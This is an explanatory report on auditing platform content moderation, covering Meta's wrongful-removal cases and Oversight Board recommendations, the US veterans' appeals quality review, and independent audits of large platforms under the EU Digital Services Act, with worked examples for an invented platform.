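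If the first explanation was right, Meta might have prevented the suspension by replaying activity from the movement's three earlier national days of action to test its limits. If the second was right, an audit of content moderation might never have examined the system responsible, because that system belonged to network security. The audit should therefore cover every system that can suspend an account. A log linking each suspension to the system and rule behind it would probably also have made the cause clear the same day.

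In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also objected that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. According to Wallace, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

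Tests before release could have caught the translation error if they had included short political comments in Brazilian Portuguese. Catching the account restrictions required live monitoring. A random sample of removals would almost never include a presidential candidate's account, but there are so few of these accounts that auditors could examine every restriction on them, including the rule applied, what triggered it and how long it took to lift. They could then check whether similar behaviour by the other candidate had led to the same result. Meta later told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This review would limit how long a mistake lasted, but it wouldn't show whether mistakes affected one candidate more often than the other.

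Wallace also reports that a US Senate candidate in Florida faced restrictions on Meta's platforms that autumn, which Meta again attributed to errors in its systems. An auditor would first need to know whether software had acted on a post, signs of a hacked account, or a burst of user reports, since each would call for a different test.

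## Turning audit findings into changes

Based on the October sample, about 6% of the invented platform's harassment removals were wrongful, twice the error budget. The auditors shouldn't fix this themselves, because if they rewrote the guideline or changed a threshold, they would be judging their own work in the next audit. They have to report the problem to people who can fix it, in a form that lets someone else check whether the fix worked.

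### What a usable finding contains

"Too many harassment removals are wrong" gives nobody a task. A usable finding might look like this.

| Part | Entry for October |
|---|---|
| Slice | Public posts removed under version 4 of the harassment rule, all languages |
| Evidence | 120 of 2,000 sampled removals wrong (6%, range 5% to 7%), against a budget of 3% |
| Cause | Guideline treats any mention of a target's whereabouts as encouragement, and the classifier learned from labels that followed it |
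| Severity | High: about 30,000 wrongful removals a month over budget |
| Owner | The executive accountable for the moderation system |
| Deadline | Guideline withdrawn within a week, retrained classifier live by 31 January |
| Retest | At most 60 wrongful removals in a new random sample of 2,000 |

Finding the cause usually takes the most work. Suppose 80 of the 120 wrongful removals were friendly mentions of someone's whereabouts, like the library post. To test whether the guideline caused the removals, the auditors can give those posts to two groups of reviewers, only one of which has seen the guideline. If the group that has seen it removes the posts and the other leaves them up, the guideline is the likely cause. Without this test, engineers might just raise the threshold, and human reviewers would keep removing friendly posts.

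The finding names one owner even though policy staff have to withdraw the guideline and engineers have to retrain the classifier. If two people owned it, each could wait for the other to act.

The retest has to use removals made after the fix. The system has about an 80% chance of passing if its new error rate is 2.7%, as the shadow test suggested, but only about a 1% chance if the rate is 4%. A system with a true rate of exactly 3% would pass only about half the time, so the target for a fix should be somewhat below the budget.

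An owner who can close a finding without the retest may close it too early. The Oversight Board attaches a test to many of its recommendations to Meta. For example, it asked Meta to show that at least 75% of a representative sample of outside researchers could do their work with the Meta Content Library, Meta's data tool. Meta marked this recommendation complete in an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025. It cited product updates and conversations with users, but no survey result.

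### Choosing a fix

Raising the removal threshold is the quickest change. Suppose it would cut the platform's monthly removals from 1,000,000 to 800,000, and wrongful removals from 60,000 to 24,000. Correct removals would fall from 940,000 to 776,000, so the platform would leave up 164,000 more posts that break the rule. It would miss between four and five more violations for every harmless post it stopped removing, and recall, the share of violations it removes, would fall from about 62% to 51%.

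The platform could instead send the 200,000 borderline posts to reviewers. At one minute each, that takes about 3,300 hours a month and requires roughly 26 full-time reviewers if each spends 130 hours a month on decisions. The table assumes reviewers judge 10% of these posts wrongly in either direction. The last row uses the results of the month in shadow mode.

| Option | Removals | Wrongful | Error rate | Extra violations left up |
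|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 6% | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 800,000 | 24,000 | 3% | 164,000 |
| Higher threshold, borderline posts reviewed | 951,200 | 27,600 | 2.9% | 16,400 |
| Retrained classifier | 960,000 | 26,000 | 2.7% | 6,000 |

Human review meets the budget only if the reviewers are wrong no more than about 12% of the time. Reviewers who still followed the faulty guideline would be wrong much more often, so the platform has to withdraw it first. Review is also slower, so real calls to harass would stay up longer.

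Retraining looks best in the table, but it is slow, and the new classifier's error rate will stay uncertain until experts have sampled its live removals. A sensible plan would be to withdraw the guideline at once, pay for the extra reviewers for two or three months, and stop the extra reviews when the new classifier passes its retest.

A good change to the public rule can make the platform's figures look worse, whereas copying the guideline into the rule would improve only the figures. If the platform let people quote abuse in order to complain about it, the 30,000 such posts it removes each month would immediately count as wrongful removals. The error rate would rise from about 6% to 9% until engineers retrained the classifier and reviewers learned the new rule. Leadership should expect this rise, or it may mistake the better rule for a failure.

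None of these changes restores posts already removed. The sample included only 120 of October's wrongful removals, and appeals had already reversed many others. To find more, engineers can run the retrained classifier over the old removals and list the posts it would have left up. If October resembled the month in shadow mode, the list would contain about 100,000 posts, 40,000 of them harmless. Reviewers could check the list in about 1,700 hours, compared with 16,700 hours for all 1,000,000 removals. The platform should check removals back to the day it introduced the guideline and cancel any penalties that came with the wrongful ones, although restoration will come too late for some users, including the one who posted the library photograph.

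### Accepting a known error

Until the retrained classifier passes, the platform will keep making more mistakes than it would like, and someone has to decide which ones to tolerate. The accountable executive could reasonably accept errors within the 3% budget, but anything above it should go back to the board or audit committee that approved it. The moderation team shouldn't make this decision, because it would be excusing its own errors, and neither should the auditors, because they will have to examine the result.

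When a platform decides to accept an error for now, the record should state the size of the error, whom it affects, which alternatives were rejected and why, and when the acceptance expires. For example, the audit committee might accept a wrongful-removal rate of up to 5% until 31 January, because a higher threshold would leave up too many threats in the meantime. The finding stays open during that time. Each month, senior management should receive a list of open, overdue and accepted findings, with the estimated number of posts each one affects. If the committee keeps renewing an acceptance, it has in effect set a new limit for that error, and it should vote on that limit openly.

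### Breast-cancer posts on Instagram and Facebook

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram for Pink October, a breast-cancer awareness campaign. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post, although the company's rules expressly allowed nudity for breast-cancer awareness. The user appealed to the company and then to the Oversight Board.

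*Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Oversight Board's decision of January 2021, concerns a breast cancer post that Facebook had removed. Facebook restored the post in early December 2020, after the Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed, and its decision calls the harm irreversible because the post had been missing for the whole breast cancer campaign. The Board asked Facebook to run a continuous internal audit of a representative sample of automated removals "to reverse and learn from enforcement mistakes".

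Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* gives the company's February 2021 reply to six recommendations, which do not include the audit. Meta disagreed with the Board that the error happened because the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. It said that some users add such words to pornography to confuse its systems, so it couldn't exempt every post that contained them. It also said that breast-cancer posts were so rare compared with real violations that the classifier had few examples to learn from.

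According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, engineers improved Instagram's ability to recognise breast cancer context from text, and deployed the change in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Meta gave the Board a figure of 1,000 for a period of about four weeks that began near the end of those 30 days. The figures don't show how many of these posts the reviewers left up, or how many harmless posts the software still removed.

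The audit came up again when Meta removed an instructional video about breast self-examination nine years after a user posted it. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* records that Meta had said it already did the audit but had published nothing to demonstrate this.

In October and November 2024, Meta wrongly removed 15 more breast-cancer posts by users in 11 countries. Six had illustrations of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told personal stories alongside photographs. Meta restored them only after the Oversight Board raised the cases. In *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (May 2025), the Board concluded that Meta had not addressed the audit recommendation. Meta had grouped it with the recommendation on improving detection and had not engaged with the procedure the Board described. Meta had also declined to guarantee that a person would review every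 appeal against a nudity removal.

Fifteen cases that reached the Board show that Meta kept making this mistake after the 2021 change and that its own appeals process failed to correct it, though they can't show how often the mistake happens.

Meta's statement that it already did the work is partly plausible, since it relabels samples of its removals to measure precision and has published the results since December 2025. But those averages don't separate automated removals from others or show whether Meta uses the errors it finds to correct the software. Meta's later summary of its work with the Board, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), doesn't mention the audit.

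The audit might have missed this problem anyway. If one automated nudity removal in 1,000 were a breast-cancer post, a random sample of 2,000 removals would contain about two. To find errors this rare, auditors would have to sample separately for each exception in the rule, for example by searching removed posts for medical terms in several languages.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

In the next case, Meta's systems detected the problem but nobody acted on it. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the post because the cartoon matched an image in a bank of material linked to criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake, although Meta said two reviewers had to agree before adding an image to that kind of bank.

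The software removed other copies too. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed and 210 won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers. Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board raised the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image. Meta then restored all the copies and cancelled the penalties, but barred the Board from publishing the number of removals, saying it didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

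The Board asked Meta to review any entry that draws many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish the banks' error rates. Meta explained in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that no single team ran all its banks, so it would introduce such reviews gradually and set time limits bank by bank. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. It refused to publish the error rates, arguing that they would mislead people without context.

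The circuit breaker is a good remedy because it works without anyone reading an alert. If Meta had set it to trip after ten successful appeals, it would have stopped the cartoon's removal after about the tenth or eleventh of the 215 appeals. However, it can't help if few people appeal, and the post in this case had been viewed only three times.

### Meta's enforcement change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a much larger response to wrongful removals. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed some of its rules on hateful speech. It also stopped searching proactively for less severe violations and would rely more on user reports to find them. Zuckerberg blamed the old approach for "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*.

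In its announcement, Meta said it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large-scale spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeated the estimate in May. The company said it had since audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes while it improved them, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review. It did not describe how it sampled decisions for the audits.

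Meta reported that mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By August, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Over the first quarter, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, and the table lists the figures Meta gave for it on Facebook.

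| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

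The clearest evidence that the changes to reduce mistakes had a downside comes from the second quarter of 2025. Meta reported that the changes had increased violent content on Facebook and that it had taken extra measures in response, but it gave no figure in its summary. We can't tell from the later figures how large the lasting effect was, because Meta had changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

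SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, argues that the fall in mistakes is a by-product of looking for fewer violations. The removal figures make this plausible. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that action against hateful content fell to its lowest level since 2018. It also points out that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the 50%.

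A count of mistakes falls whenever a platform removes less. If the invented platform halved its removals to 500,000 and 6% were still wrong, it could announce 50% fewer mistakes but would still be at twice its error budget. Meta's precision has probably improved somewhat as well. The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80% to 90%, compared with about 90% in the figures Meta published a year later, but the two may not cover the same kinds of removals.

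Stable prevalence is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Meta changed some of its rules and posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, however many people see them. The Oversight Board criticised the overhaul in April 2025 and made 17 recommendations, which according to InnovationAus included better enforcement against bullying and harassment.

Accepting more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrongful removals is a legitimate choice, and Meta was unusually open in linking part of the rise in violent content to its own decision. But its reports included no limit for either kind of error, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta's leadership accepted the rise in advance or only discovered it later.

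### Evidence from US veterans' appeals

An organisation can run a careful review for years without improving its decisions. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges hear appeals from veterans refused disability payments and other benefits. Between 2003 and 2016, the board had a team of lawyers check a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft.

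*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used nearly 600,000 cases to compare those randomly selected for review with similar unreviewed ones. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to a higher court or how often that court sent cases back (remanded them).

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because the team's work also produced the board's official accuracy rate, so correcting more errors meant reporting more errors. The board told Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the decisions that veterans appealed after the team had passed them as error-free, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). David Ames, a co-author who had run the review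 office, called the accuracy rate an "essentially arbitrary number". A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, argues that the board used the programme to placate Congress, and recommends combining internal management with outside oversight.

Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and the court often objects to a judge's explanation without reversing the result, so the three-quarters figure isn't an error rate. The review team also used a much narrower standard than the court. Reviewers flagged only errors that the board considered "undebatable", according to later testimony to Congress (Curda, 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). Judges could ignore the memos, and the board didn't track whether they corrected anything.

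The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made four recommendations in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) and lists each with a responsible official, a status and the latest evidence. Since December 2024, judges have had ten days to state whether they will correct an error, and the GAO has closed that recommendation. This is an improvement, but the judges' statements don't show whether the court now sends back fewer cases. A recommendation to study the causes of common errors was still open in March 2025. The board rejected another, on consistency between judges, as a threat to their independence. The GAO has left it open and published both sides' reasons, which is a good model for recording a disagreement.

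For platforms, the study is mainly a warning about incentives. A moderation team that publishes its own precision figure has a similar reason to define errors narrowly, and a memo to the person who made a mistake may change nothing. The study is weaker evidence about fixes to a whole system, because a platform can change tens of thousands of decisions by correcting one guideline, whereas the veterans' board had to persuade individual judges. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases could also have missed a benefit to both, for example if judges learned from the memos and wrote better decisions in all their cases.

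Platforms could run a similar test on purpose. The invented platform could give corrected guidance to a random half of its review teams first, then compare the two halves' error rates after a month. The owner would then know whether the guidance works before closing the finding.

### Why findings stall

Managers' targets often get in the way of changes. A manager with a target for low prevalence will resist a higher threshold, because it leaves more violations up. A manager whose bonus depends on growth may object to paying for 3,300 hours of review, or to any check that delays posts. At the veterans' board, about 100 staff lawyers sent Congress a statement of lost confidence in 2017, complaining of higher production quotas, mismanagement and poor training. The platform can reduce the conflict between targets and changes by adding the error budget to the same managers' targets, as long as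 someone else measures it.

Staff cuts do damage that is harder to notice. The owner of a finding leaves, nobody takes it over, and the deadline passes. Curda reports that staffing problems kept the veterans' board from recording, for all of the 2020 fiscal year and half of 2022, why the court sent cases back, so the board could no longer tell which errors to fix first. Meta likewise cited limited resources when it dropped the proposal to track hateful content by target group. An audit committee should therefore require a new owner before the old one leaves and treat any finding without an owner as overdue.

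Companies may also fear that their findings will end up in court. Someone injured after a missed threat could sue the invented platform and demand its internal documents. A note showing that executives had chosen to leave up 164,000 more violations a month would be damaging evidence. Lawyers may advise staff to write less down, or may run the audit themselves so that legal privilege might keep it confidential. If they restrict the report too tightly, the engineers who have to fix the classifier may never read it.

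These precautions offer less protection than they seem to. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally covers communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The platform's logs would still record 47,000 successful appeals against October's removals. A dated record of the options, the reasons and the deadline at least gives the company a reasoned decision to defend. Lawyers can review the record's wording, but they shouldn't be able to remove the figures or the owner's name.

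## Having outside auditors examine the platform

The invented platform's internal auditors work for the company whose mistakes they count. If the DSA classifies the platform as very large, an outside firm must also audit it every year, and the firm's report becomes public. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can consider the results.

### The yearly audit under the DSA

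Article 37 of the DSA applies to very large platforms and search engines (Council of the EU, 2022). Their providers choose the auditor and pay for the audit, which covers all their duties under the Act's third chapter, from handling complaints to assessing systemic risks, and any commitments they have made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, and its preamble counts even a one-off test of a moderation system as another service. If the invented platform paid a firm to relabel its October sample, that firm couldn't carry out the next statutory audit.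 But the platform still decides whom to hire next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. For each duty, the conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's benchmarks. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance either way has to explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion.

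The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative. If a platform had 50 duties, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, its overall opinion would be negative about 95% of the time. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how many problems the auditor found.

Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has one month to adopt an implementation report on the auditor's recommendations. It can refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any other steps it has taken. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit is complete. The public version can leave out confidential information.

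### What the auditor examines and when it must test

Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls, the processes and tests it uses to check its own compliance. It must also hand over its benchmarks and all present and past measurements. The invented platform would have to supply its 3% error budget, the October estimate of 6% and every weekly sample since. The auditor can also demand logs, access to test environments, and interviews with engineers and internal auditors. If outside contractors review posts, the auditor can ask for their training material and guidance, which would include the faulty guideline.

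The auditor must always test the controls. For example, if the platform claims that two people label every sampled removal, the auditor could pick 50 removals and look for both labels. The auditor must also analyse the platform's records to judge whether the platform actually met its duty. It has to test the moderation system directly only if it has reasonable doubts about the information it received or considers such tests necessary. Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, from regulators' reports and guidance, or from events during the audit.

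The regulation's preamble goes further and recommends tests for algorithmic systems in general, such as independently reproducing accuracy figures, collecting live data and trying to fool the system. But a preamble only guides how people interpret a law, so an auditor who has no doubts can probably check only controls and records.

On the invented platform, users won 47,000 appeals against October's removals, although the error budget allowed only 30,000 mistakes. That should give any auditor reasonable doubts and lead them to draw a fresh sample of removals. The platform can't interfere with the sampling, and the auditor has to justify the sample's size and method. The sample must also represent the whole audited period, and October alone wouldn't, because the platform withdrew the guideline in November.

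The auditor's criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks. A platform with a 6% error rate clearly fails if its error budget is 3%. A competitor with the same error rate would pass if its budget were 10%, and could not fail on this measure if it had no budget. The auditor can criticise a lax benchmark, but if the platform has met it, under the regulation the criticism counts as a comment on a positive conclusion. A platform that sets a strict target therefore runs a risk of failing that it could avoid by being vaguer.

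### Results since 2024

The fullest counts come from the accounting firm KPMG. It is a DSA auditor, so it assesses some of its own audits and has a commercial interest in the system's reputation. Its *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) covers the first 19 reports, and its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 from the second cycle.

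| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement. But the percentages for single duties exclude disclaimers, so a duty drops out of the comparison when an auditor stops giving a conclusion on it. If an auditor replaced a negative conclusion with a disclaimer, the share of negative conclusions would fall even if the platform had fixed nothing. Disclaimers were common from the start. In 2024, KPMG found more than one at nine of the 19 platforms.

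Auditors also handled similar situations differently. Zalando's auditor issued disclaimers on provisions that nobody could test yet, while other auditors left such provisions out or gave a positive conclusion. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Part of that change may come from how the conclusions were counted, because Wikipedia's 2025 report gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article.

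In the 2025 reports, auditors criticised platforms on several moderation duties. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to contest it, and 43% of platforms received a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15%. For the duty to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations with recognised expertise, the share rose from zero to 23%. Platforms did better on statements of reasons, where the share receiving a negative conclusion on the main duty fell from 26% to 5%.

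Most of these failures concern delays, missing information and weak procedures. Article 14(4) is the duty most closely related to wrongful removals. It requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, and no platform received a negative conclusion on it in 2025. According to KPMG, the platforms met this duty mostly through processes and controls covered by other articles. KPMG's explanation doesn't mention anyone checking whether removed posts had broken the rules, so the lack of negative conclusions is very weak evidence that few removals were wrong.

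The 2026 reports are still coming out, so there is no full count yet. Some were missing on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) described the first findings in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The results may also be hard to compare with those from earlier years. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the new cycle adds the EU's disinformation code for platforms that have signed it, and that auditors may use new guidelines on protecting minors.

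In 2026, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across the whole site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning. An auditor can repeat a negative conclusion every year, but it cannot force the platform to change.

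### X and its two auditors

In December 2023, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over its management of systemic risks. X hired FTI for its first DSA audit, which was complete by late August 2024. FTI was the only first-year auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, John Albert's analysis for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory.

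FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but didn't produce the document. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without considering that leaving the posts up might also create risk.

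X responded formally in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Albert recounts that X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law's meaning was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

X had a point, since it might have had to redo its risk assessment if the Commission read the law differently. But the DSA itself lists recommendations, moderation, advertising and data practices as factors a platform must consider. A later decision might change how X should assess them, but was very unlikely to let X skip them.

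X then replaced FTI with BDO, which examined the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to X (2025). BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating, so readers can't tell from the second audit whether X fixed the gaps that FTI had criticized.

Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. X's motive isn't documented, and changing auditors can be healthy; some other EU audit rules require it. Still, X's new auditor, BDO, belonged to an industry group that recommended withholding opinions in this way, so X could have predicted the result. Among the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Most of the others kept a firm that had given them a negative overall opinion, so there isn't yet a general pattern of platforms dismissing critical auditors.

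According to KPMG, X's second audit, by BDO, ended in a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, even though every conclusion on an individual duty was positive or positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. The regulation provides for a negative overall opinion when at least one conclusion is negative, so BDO's opinion is hard to reconcile with the rules and gives X no particular failure to correct.

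After fining X over transparency in December 2025, the European Commission accepted an action plan that requires a separate outside audit of X's changes. X must fully implement any recommendations the auditor makes. This is much stricter than Article 37, which lets a platform reject recommendations if it gives reasons. The Commission accepted the plan even though the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged its audit measures insufficient.

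### Why auditors withhold conclusions

EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, the industry group that BDO followed. The group advises that auditors should in many cases give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. In the first cycle, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on systemic risk for this reason. Judging by KPMG's percentages, auditors gave no conclusion on risk mitigation for four of the 23 platforms in 2025.

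The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability, because a platform or regulator could challenge an auditor whose opinion the Commission later contradicted. Both concerns are understandable, but the second is about protecting the audit firm rather than the public.

Albert also reports that the jurist Daniel Holznagel doubts the legal basis for such disclaimers. The regulation's text gives this objection some support. Auditors may leave a question open if they can't reach reasonable assurance, but that standard doesn't require certainty, and someone else could always hold evidence an auditor hasn't seen. The regulation also requires tests where an auditor has reasonable doubts, and it counts outside signs of risk as grounds for doubt. A formal investigation seems to be such a sign, which suggests that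 the auditor should test more.

FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation, although it doesn't show that those conclusions were right. An auditor could more easily defend a disclaimer by identifying the missing evidence and describing its attempts to get it. An ongoing investigation alone is a poor reason for a disclaimer, because investigations and court appeals can take years, and the most disputed duties would go without an independent conclusion during that time.

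### A comparison of the YouTube, Meta and TikTok audits

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) compares four first-cycle audit reports, about 180 pages in all. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper describes how the auditors examined three duties that require technical checks.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
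|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends posts | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not tell whether the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported checking how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted users' stated ages; Meta showed no ads to minors | Gave a disclaimer on the broader duty to protect minors |
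| Target no ads using sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such data | Pointed to a contract assigning responsibility for the data | Tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords |

EY used different methods for YouTube and Meta, although the legal duties were the same. Its Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions, despite covering separate services. TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted to lacking evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. If this pattern is common, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who don't disclose the limits of their evidence.

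The study can't establish that the unexplained checks were poor, because Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe the methods. Four reports from the first year are also a small sample, and none of the three duties concerns whether a platform removed the right posts.

The researchers propose adding audits with simulated users. An auditor would create accounts with chosen ages and interests, have software browse with them for days or weeks, and record the platform's responses. To test for profiled advertising, the auditor would have some accounts pose as users aged 14 to 17 and others as users aged 18 to 25, with the same interests. The accounts would browse for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would then compare how many ads matched each group's interests.

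This method measures what the live system does, rather than what its documentation describes. Earlier research cited in the study found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have been wrong about how the system worked.

The test that Solarova and colleagues propose could lead auditors to conclude wrongly that a platform profiles minors. They would infer profiling if minors didn't see significantly fewer matching ads than adults. With too few accounts, a real difference might not reach statistical significance. A platform might also show a game ad beside a gaming video because of the video, without using a profile of the viewer. They acknowledge other problems, including artificial behaviour, results that are hard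 to replicate, and the need to build new software for each platform.

An auditor could submit test posts to see whether the moderation system removes a friendly mention of someone's whereabouts. Like other hand-picked tests, this would reveal a fault but not how often it occurs. Measuring that requires a random sample of real removals, which Article 37 auditors can demand but most outside researchers can't.

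### Do the audits only check paperwork?

Albert argues that first-year auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments and connected each risk to a response. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for deciding when a new feature's likely "critical impact" requires a risk assessment before launch. The auditors could make these recommendations without deciding whether a particular launch had needed an assessment.

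In the auditors' defence, the DSA doesn't define "critical impact" or set an acceptable level of risk. An auditor who chose a figure would in effect be writing the rule as well as judging compliance with it. KPMG found that many of the platforms' own benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to test. Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid standards could suit some platforms badly and become outdated as systems change.

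This defence is convincing for systemic risk in the first year, when nobody had audited these duties before. It is less convincing for measurable moderation duties, because an auditor needs no new legal standard to count late notices, recalculate a published error rate or check whether software removed a post without a reviewer. The defence will also weaken as the Commission issues guidance and decisions that auditors can use as benchmarks.

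Checking paperwork also has some value. The negative conclusions about notices and trusted flaggers identified real failures, and a platform that doesn't log its decisions can't find its own mistakes. But a platform could improve its documents until it passes without reducing its rate of wrongful removals. Albert sees this risk even in FTI's audit of X, which was critical but still concentrated on procedures.

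### What to put in the internal audit file

A good internal audit file would help an outside auditor test whether removals were right. For October, the invented platform should supply the records it preserved, the full list of removals, the dated sampling plan, and every label on the 2,000 sampled posts, with the experts' reasons. The auditor could use this material to run several checks:

- To test whether the list is complete, it could take successful appeals and statements of reasons from separate records and look for the matching removals.
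- To test the labels, its own experts could judge 200 of the 1,880 removals that the internal audit called correct. If they found no mistakes, the true share of mislabelled posts among the 1,880 would probably be below 1.5%, or about 28 posts. The sample's error rate could then be at most about 7.4% instead of 6%.
- To test whether the internal sample was representative, it could draw 500 new removals from the full list. If the platform had reported an error rate of 3% and the true rate was 6%, this sample would expose the difference about nine times in ten.
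- To test the moderation system itself, it could run friendly mentions of someone's whereabouts, veiled threats and quoted abuse through the preserved model, at the thresholds in force that month.

The auditor's experts should work from the public rule alone, without seeing the internal answers. The file should also include the sample of posts left up, so the auditor can check the estimate of missed violations.

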